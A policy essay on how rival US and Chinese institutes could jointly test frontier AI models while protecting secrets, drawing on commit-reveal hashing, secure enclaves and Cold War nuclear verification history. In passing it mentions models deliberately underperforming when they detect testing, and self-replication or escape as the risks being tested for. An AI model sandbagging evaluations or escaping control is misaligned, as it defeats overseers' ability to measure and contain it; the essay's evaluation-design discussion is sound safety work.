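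Classification is a separate barrier. The US government's hacking benchmark and the standards behind its voluntary testing framework are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies can assess their own models against the benchmark, so some of their staff will know what it contains and would have to avoid revealing it while designing a similar test with Chinese colleagues. Designing replication tests would also be awkward for them, because those tests can involve hacking.

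Trump's June order is apparently also why CAISI stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause while agencies carried out the order.

### Chinese secrecy law

Chinese law is at least as broad. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lets officials classify scientific and technological matters. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of "important data". Since a revision in 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law has also covered documents and data that concern national security but are not state secrets. These categories are so wide that a Chinese tester would need written permission from the authorities to be sure a score was safe to share.

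Private Chinese companies have asked top AI researchers to hand over their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang have also warned AI leaders against visiting the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that the officials feared the visitors would reveal China's progress, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. A joint test that required Chinese engineers to travel to an American laboratory would therefore be unlikely to start.

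### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Their advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

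The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", as Lim and Kok report. The White House had made a similar complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, argued then that abilities gained this way might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

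The dispute affects joint testing because a test also produces many answers. In the international network's hacking exercise, each model could use up to about 3 billion tokens in total, comparable to the "billions" in the agencies' complaint. Much of this would be poor training material, since agents reread the same text and repeat failed commands, but records of a frontier model completing long tasks would be useful.

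American companies would want foreign testers to see as few transcripts as possible, but the testers would want to see all of them to check for cheating and weak elicitation. One compromise would be to let the testers read a random sample on the company's premises and take no copies. They might miss rare behaviour, and the company would still risk them remembering something useful.

Some former American officials think the flow of information would also benefit Washington. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" and into its successes and failures.

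Chu has a good point about what Americans cannot learn by downloading a model, such as how Chinese developers test unreleased systems and what has gone wrong in their laboratories. The case for exchanging scores on released models is weaker, because CAISI can measure those itself. Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which would give a Chinese security official who read it good reason to send fewer experts and tell them to say less.

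### Matching remedies to secrets

| What a result exposes | Possible remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The ability of an unreleased model | Report only a pass or a fail | Several such reports can reveal the score |
| Elicitation techniques | Have a neutral third country run the test | The third country learns both sides' techniques |
| The test tasks | Run the test on secure hardware that hides them from the developer | Both sides must trust the maker of the chip |
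| Weaknesses in safeguards | Share methods of looking for them, but no scores or findings | Neither side learns how safe the other's models are |
| Access to the model | Test only released open-weight models, or use cryptographic proofs | The first misses secret models, and the second is slow |

For a pass-or-fail report, the institutes would agree on a limit and state whether a model was above it, below it or too close to it to tell. Information barriers in nuclear inspections similarly show a yes-or-no answer instead of a measurement.

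However, several answers about the same model can together reveal its exact score. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 100, a rival who could choose the limits would need at most seven yes-or-no answers to find it, because each answer roughly halves the possibilities. The two sides should therefore fix one limit in advance and refuse to answer questions about any other.

Each government could also issue a single monthly report covering all its developers, so that the other government could not count the models or tell which company owned them. A failing report would still reveal that a developer in that country had built a dangerous model. A missing report after a year of passes would reveal nearly as much.

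The easiest first step is to share methods without scores. However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a backdoor in jointly built verification software and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Testing only released open-weight models also avoids most of the legal trouble, since American export rules exempt widely distributed software. But the results come late, because by the time a model is available to download, its developer may have been using a stronger one internally for months.

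A neutral country such as Singapore could receive each side's techniques, run the test and report only the result. Its institute would hold secrets from both countries, which would make it an obvious target for spies. American law might also obstruct this arrangement. Lutnick's June order applied to all foreigners, so Singaporean testers would have needed a licence just as Chinese ones would.

### A sealed answer, step by step

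Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have each run the same replication test on the same open-weight model, and neither wants to reveal its score first. Whichever reports second could change its score to look more competent or avoid an argument. They can prevent this with a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint.

A good hash function has two properties, which Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, also require for their own testing scheme. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a fingerprint to the text, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. The exchange would go like this:

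1. The institutes agree on the hash function, a deadline and the exact wording of the statement each will make.
2. Each writes its statement in private. CAISI's is "CAISI, replication test 1, 62 successes in 100", and the laboratory's is "Shanghai AI Laboratory, replication test 1, 41 successes in 100".
3. Each adds a secret random number, dozens of digits long, to the end of its statement.
4. Each puts the whole text through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint.
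5. Once both fingerprints are public, each institute reveals its statement and its random number.
6. Each puts the other's text through the same function and checks that the fingerprint matches the published one.

If the laboratory saw CAISI's 62 and tried to claim 60 instead of 41, its text would no longer match its fingerprint. The random number is necessary because without it, either institute could instantly calculate the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matched the other's. The institute's name is necessary too, because otherwise a dishonest institute could publish a copy of the other's fingerprint, wait for the other to reveal its text, and copy that as well.

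An institute could still look at the other's result and then refuse to reveal its own. To discourage this, each could leave a sealed copy of its text with a third country before step 4. The rules must also allow only one fingerprint per test. Otherwise an institute could publish several, each for a different score, and later reveal only the score that suited it best.

The two sides could also delay revealing scores. A developer might publish the fingerprint of an unreleased model's score today and the score itself six months later. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, new models will by then have about three times the tested model's horizon, so a rival would gain much less from the score. The other country could still confirm afterwards what the developer had known and when.

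A matching fingerprint proves only that the institute did not change its answer. An institute that made no effort to elicit the model's abilities could commit to a score of zero and reveal it honestly. It could also have tested the wrong model. Adding a fingerprint of the model's weights to the statement would let the other side check this for an open-weight model, but for a secret model they would have nothing to compare the fingerprint with.

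### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof could partly solve that problem by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes how this could work for AI. A developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's secret weights, then sends each of the model's answers with a proof that those weights produced it. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights.

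Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, to work this way. But these proofs have traditionally needed a great deal of computing, and models of that size are near the limit of what they can handle. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. An agent attempting to replicate itself may generate text for hours or days, and the developer's proof would have to cover all of it.

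The proofs also protect the model's owner better than the tester. *NanoZK* (2026) presents a system that hides the model's weights from the tester but lets the owner read the questions. If a Chinese institute tested an American company's model this way, the company would see the institute's tasks. The proof would not show that the company had submitted its most capable model, because the company could publish the fingerprint of a weaker one and answer every question truthfully.

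Proofs of training might help with that, because they are meant to show how a developer produced a particular set of weights. But they are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources they would need for models with up to 13 billion parameters, while Trask and colleagues describe frontier models as growing beyond trillions of parameters.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can hide the model from the tester and the tasks from the developer. It relies on an enclave, a protected mode of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint, sends in its secrets encrypted, and gets back only what both have agreed to release.

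Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave could take both figures, output the richer person's name and delete the rest. It could likewise compare a model's score with a limit and release only "above" or "below".

Schnabl and colleagues built an early version of an enclave for testing AI models. It took in a model and a set of tests, produced a single result, and signed a statement tying that result to the fingerprints of both. A user could later check that a company was running the model that had passed. This would answer the question the sealed exchange leaves open, at least for models a company offers to the public.

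The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens a second. At that speed, one replication attempt of 2.5 million tokens would take more than two weeks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on a standard AI chip.

Newer chips have removed most of that slowdown. In a pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026, Google put its closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip for which the protection slows computing by less than 5%. AVERI, an independent institute, tested the model with questions never before given to any model, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of secret questions. The enclave kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from the testers.

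OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot that involved Anthropic and UK AISI but used the long-obsolete GPT-2 and five rows of test data. CAISI has agreed to study private testing methods with OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for both pilots, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

The Google pilot is good evidence that two organisations can keep secrets from each other during a simple test, but it does not yet show how rivals could test for loss of control. The pilot's questions needed only written answers, and the model fitted on one chip, whereas a replication test would need tools, a simulated network and probably many chips working together. AVERI's staff also read the model's answers, so a similar test with a Chinese institute would still give the institute material for distillation.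 Avoiding that would require an automatic grader to mark the answers inside the enclave, and such graders make mistakes.

The testers also had to trust Google more than a rival government would. Google could not easily rewrite its model to use only public code, so AVERI accepted some software it could not inspect. Google's own service also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues hope to fix these problems. They say legal agreements and code reviews now cause more delay than the computing does, and the legal agreements would presumably take longer between American and Chinese parties.

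Even if Google fixed all this, both sides would still have to trust the chip. An enclave keeps its secrets only if the chip's manufacturer and the computer's operator do not collude to open it. The pilot used Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, and Beijing would assume that Washington could pressure all three companies. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre.

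Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. An American chip and a Chinese chip could each run the same test on the same model. But both chips would then hold the model's weights and the test's tasks, and anyone who broke into either chip could take them.

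## What do Cold War precedents show?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists took almost 40 years to learn to measure each other's nuclear explosions. Politics caused much of the delay, but at first the scientists also could not agree on what their instruments had recorded. The methods they developed now help monitor the world for secret tests.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on nuclear testing. The main technical problem was telling underground explosions from earthquakes, which shake the ground in much the same way. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted scientists to design a monitoring system before any political talks began. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first called this a delaying tactic but then accepted it.

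According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible. The Americans sent scientists, with three junior diplomats as observers, but the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. A similar mismatch occurred when American and Chinese officials met in the same city in 2024 to discuss AI.

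Experts from eight countries met for seven weeks that summer. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 monitoring stations to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Both sides accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land and ten on ships, which they expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. They did not settle who could order an inspection when the stations could not identify an event.

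New data undermined the agreement within months. In October the United States exploded several more devices underground, and the strongest part of the signal was only about 60% as large as Rainier had led scientists to expect. The ground's first movement, then the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, was also harder to make out. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that senior officials discussed the problem in late December, after seismologists had told them that the experts' claims about five-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones.

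The officials decided to show the data to Soviet diplomats on 5 January and to the American public the next day, although some journalists had already heard about it. They thought that publishing first would make Moscow doubt their motives. Moscow was suspicious anyway, and its diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. It did not send seismologists to discuss the data until November 1959.

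### One set of data, two answers

At those meetings the scientists divided by nationality, as Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

| Question | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Was the American seismograph good enough? | Yes, it was the best available | No, it distorted the signals |
| Which readings should count? | All of them | Not those from distances at which the waves are weak |
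| What magnitude does a one-kiloton explosion produce? | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| How many earthquakes a year are stronger than that? | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| Could a large cavity muffle an explosion? | Yes, by up to 300 times | Probably not, and it might even strengthen the signal |

The magnitudes come from two formulas for the same few explosions. The Americans used M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. At 20 kilotons the formulas differ by about a tenth of a magnitude, but at one kiloton they differ by more than half a magnitude. The choice of formula mattered most for small explosions, which a cheating country would be most likely to use.

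Barth found no evidence that the scientists were insincere. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban, defended the theory about cavities alongside Albert Latter, who opposed a ban. The data were uncertain enough that honest people could interpret them in two ways, and each delegation settled on the interpretation that suited its government.

The American, British and Soviet delegations could not agree on a joint conclusion, so each attached its own to the report. In 1963 their governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

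Later measurements favoured the Soviet side on the main point. The American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. But the Soviet scientists were wrong about cavities. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the American theory, though the muffling was weaker than Latter had predicted.

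Neither formula could have been right everywhere, because the same explosion produces different magnitudes in different rock. Under the later formulas that Richards and Zavales give, a one-kiloton explosion would register about magnitude 3.9 in Nevada and 4.5 at the main Soviet test site. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, their modern figures imply that about 9,000 earthquakes a year would be stronger than the Nevada explosion and about 2,700 would be stronger than the Soviet one.

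The quarrel did lead the United States to fund better science. It had spent about $0.7 million a year on seismology before 1960. By 1970 it had spent about $450 million on a research programme for detecting nuclear tests, according to a history by NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear explosions. The programme included 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as American negotiators had wanted in 1963, but governments did not adopt a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

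### The Group of Scientific Experts

After another inconclusive meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional conferences would never produce a working system. According to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing body, the Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976 to design a network for sharing seismic data. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon joined.

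The group practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so countries could take part without revealing much about their weapons. It divided the data into two levels. Level I summarized each signal, including its arrival time and strength. Level II was mostly full recordings, which stations sent only on request. An AI test score is similar to Level I data, and the complete transcript of a run is similar to Level II.

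The group ran three large trials, each more demanding than the one before.

| Trial | Participants | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Summaries |
| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Summaries and full recordings |
| January 1995–early 2000 | 60 countries by the end | Continuous data from the main stations |

The Soviet Union had preferred to move in small steps, but in July 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it proposed exchanging full recordings. At the group's session that March, some delegations insisted that its work was linked to progress on a treaty banning all tests, while others thought such matters were outside the scientists' responsibilities, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986). China attended the same session, and by 1991 the group's reports listed it among the countries contributing national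 research. American and Chinese specialists have therefore designed a monitoring system together before, as members of a large international group.

The trials were most useful for finding faults. The 1984 trial showed that stations needed better equipment and common standards. In 1991 data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, all analysed the results, and the group concluded that the final system should have only one centre. The United States paid for a prototype that cost about $30 million a year, then gave the software to the new treaty organisation in Vienna.

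The Vienna network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force, although NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* counts 187 signatories and 178 ratifications. The United States and China have both signed but not ratified it.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the limit to a disagreement within the US government. The arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Richard Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons development.

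For years the US government suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the yield limit. American analysts estimated Soviet yields with a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so the formula overestimated Soviet yields. The Americans had seen this effect in their own tests, when the formula put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 an official panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 until 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

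In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They carried out the first in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. President Ronald Reagan said on the day of the Nevada explosion that the purpose was to help the two countries agree on verification measures for the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

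The United States preferred to measure a bomb's yield with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened.

The Nevada result was embarrassing. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismic instruments, of a type American officials had called unreliable, measured 140 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty. This was reasonable because CORRTEX had an error of about 30%, but Washington had made less allowance for uncertainty when judging Soviet tests.

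The Soviet explosion showed how misleading the older method could be. The two bombs had similar yields, but one of NORSAR's arrays in Norway measured magnitudes of 5.1 for the American test and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, gave a more plausible result. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) used them in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* to estimate the Soviet yield at 118 kilotons.

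Both governments still had secrets to protect. Lamb, a physicist who studied methods like CORRTEX, considered them more intrusive than seismic ones. A US Energy Department file list at the National Archives includes an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", presumably meant to stop the cable from picking up details of the bomb's design. The US government also refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test or the yields the Soviet Union had given it for five earlier tests, although van der Vink and Paine say it had Soviet permission. Without those figures, outside scientists could not fully check which method worked best.

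The US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, 16 years after it was signed, but van der Vink and Paine regard much of the effort as a diversion. CORRTEX works only if a country announces a test and lets foreigners prepare a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the US government welcomed the time spent on CORRTEX because it delayed a complete test ban. A joint AI test limited to models that developers volunteered could also become a diversion if governments used it to put off examining other models.

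Private scientists had moved faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations in both countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets* quotes a project seismologist as saying the Soviet stations had been supplying data since March 1987. That year the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 more stations, while complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory.

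### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

A treaty limiting the number of warheads might require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held one. Radiation detectors can help, but the radiation also reveals details of the warhead's design. In July 1989 American scientists, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, measured gamma rays from a cruise missile warhead aboard a Soviet ship in the Black Sea. The readings showed uranium and plutonium, along with more detail than either government would want to disclose routinely.

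American and Russian laboratories later developed information barriers to solve this problem. The detector and a computer sit inside a shielded box. The computer compares the readings with agreed limits and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspectors see. In 1996 the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency began a project to use such boxes on material from dismantled weapons. A box could show whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component.

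Both the host and the inspectors had to trust the box. If the inspectors supplied it, it might contain a hidden device to record the host's secrets, and if the host supplied it, it might be rigged to show a green light for an empty container. The project ended in 2002, and neither country put the system into regular use. Secure chips for testing AI have the same weakness, because each side would have to trust hardware that the other might have rigged.

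A green light also showed only that the container held the right kind and amount of plutonium, not that it held a working warhead. A "pass" on one replication task would be similarly narrow, and officials who saw only the result might forget this.

### The US–China laboratory exchanges

The closest precedent is a series of US–China exchanges that began after the Cold War. In 1994 the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began technical exchanges with Chinese institutions, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The scientists worked on ways to verify arms control agreements and to guard and account for nuclear material. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

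The exchanges ended amid a spying scandal. In May 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, published a declassified report accusing China of stealing design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads, including the W88. The Cox Report also warned that China used scientific exchanges to collect intelligence. The Chinese government denied the charges.

American intelligence agencies had reached a more cautious conclusion that April. They believed spying had given China classified information and probably helped its weapons programme. But they could not tell how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from published material, contact with foreign scientists and its own research. Scholars at Stanford later criticised the Cox Report for errors and unsupported conclusions.

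The Cox Report dated the alleged W88 theft to before the exchanges began, so the exchanges could not have been the source. They ended anyway because meetings with Chinese weapons scientists had become very hard to defend. Congress also tightened the rules on foreign visitors to the laboratories.

A joint AI test could end the same way even if nothing leaked. American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and a new theft case could make any contact with Chinese testers look reckless. The testers could record everything they showed each other, which would help them answer false accusations but might not protect them in a panic. In the nuclear case, the two countries eventually resumed work on guarding nuclear material and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

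### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what an explosion's yield meant, even when they disagreed about how to estimate it. The country that exploded a bomb could also analyse the debris to get a better measurement and check other methods against it. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a model's ability to replicate, so two AI institutes whose scores match could both be underestimating it. Unlike a bomb, a model could also perform worse because it detects that it is being tested.

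Outsiders could monitor nuclear tests without the testing country's permission. NORSAR measured explosions in Kazakhstan from 4,000 kilometres away, but a model running inside a company produces no comparable signal. Testing unreleased models is therefore more like inspecting warheads, and no system for doing that has yet entered regular use. Testing open-weight models is closer to seismology, because any country can check the result itself.

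Governments also owned the bombs and the test sites, so two leaders at a summit could order a joint experiment. To order a similar experiment on frontier AI models, an American president would need a new law or the consent of the private companies that own most of them.

Another difference is how fast AI changes. The Group of Scientific Experts took eight years to reach its first large trial. The Joint Verification Experiment took only nine months from agreement to the second explosion, but new AI models could make a test outdated even in that time. An AI agreement would have to set a fixed testing procedure while allowing the tasks and limits to change.

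The nuclear comparison is too pessimistic in one way. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would cheat, and a test that exposed cheating would hurt one side and help the other. An escaped AI model could also harm the country that built it, so the US and Chinese governments both have a reason to want accurate test results.

The 1958 experts based a monitoring system on one explosion and had no agreed way to revise it, so the Soviet Union treated their report as binding and the new data as a trick. This was their most avoidable mistake, and it would be just as easy to make with AI. American and Chinese testers could decide in advance when to review their conclusions, which test runs to count and how to analyse them. They could also follow the Group of Scientific Experts by practising on harmless cases and exchanging summaries before full records.

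Keeping the testers independent of officials who want a particular answer would help. Van der Vink and Paine blame much of the delay over the 150-kiloton limit on a conflict of interest, because the American institutions that judged whether test limits could be verified also opposed stricter limits. An AI institute that promotes its country's companies, or that answers to officials who do, would have a similar conflict.

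Lonergan compares the current US–China AI arrangements to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and reduce the risk of accidental conflict. By that standard, regular technical meetings would be worthwhile even if they never led to a treaty. The seismologists began their trials 12 years before governments adopted the test ban, so they had a tested system ready when the politics changed.
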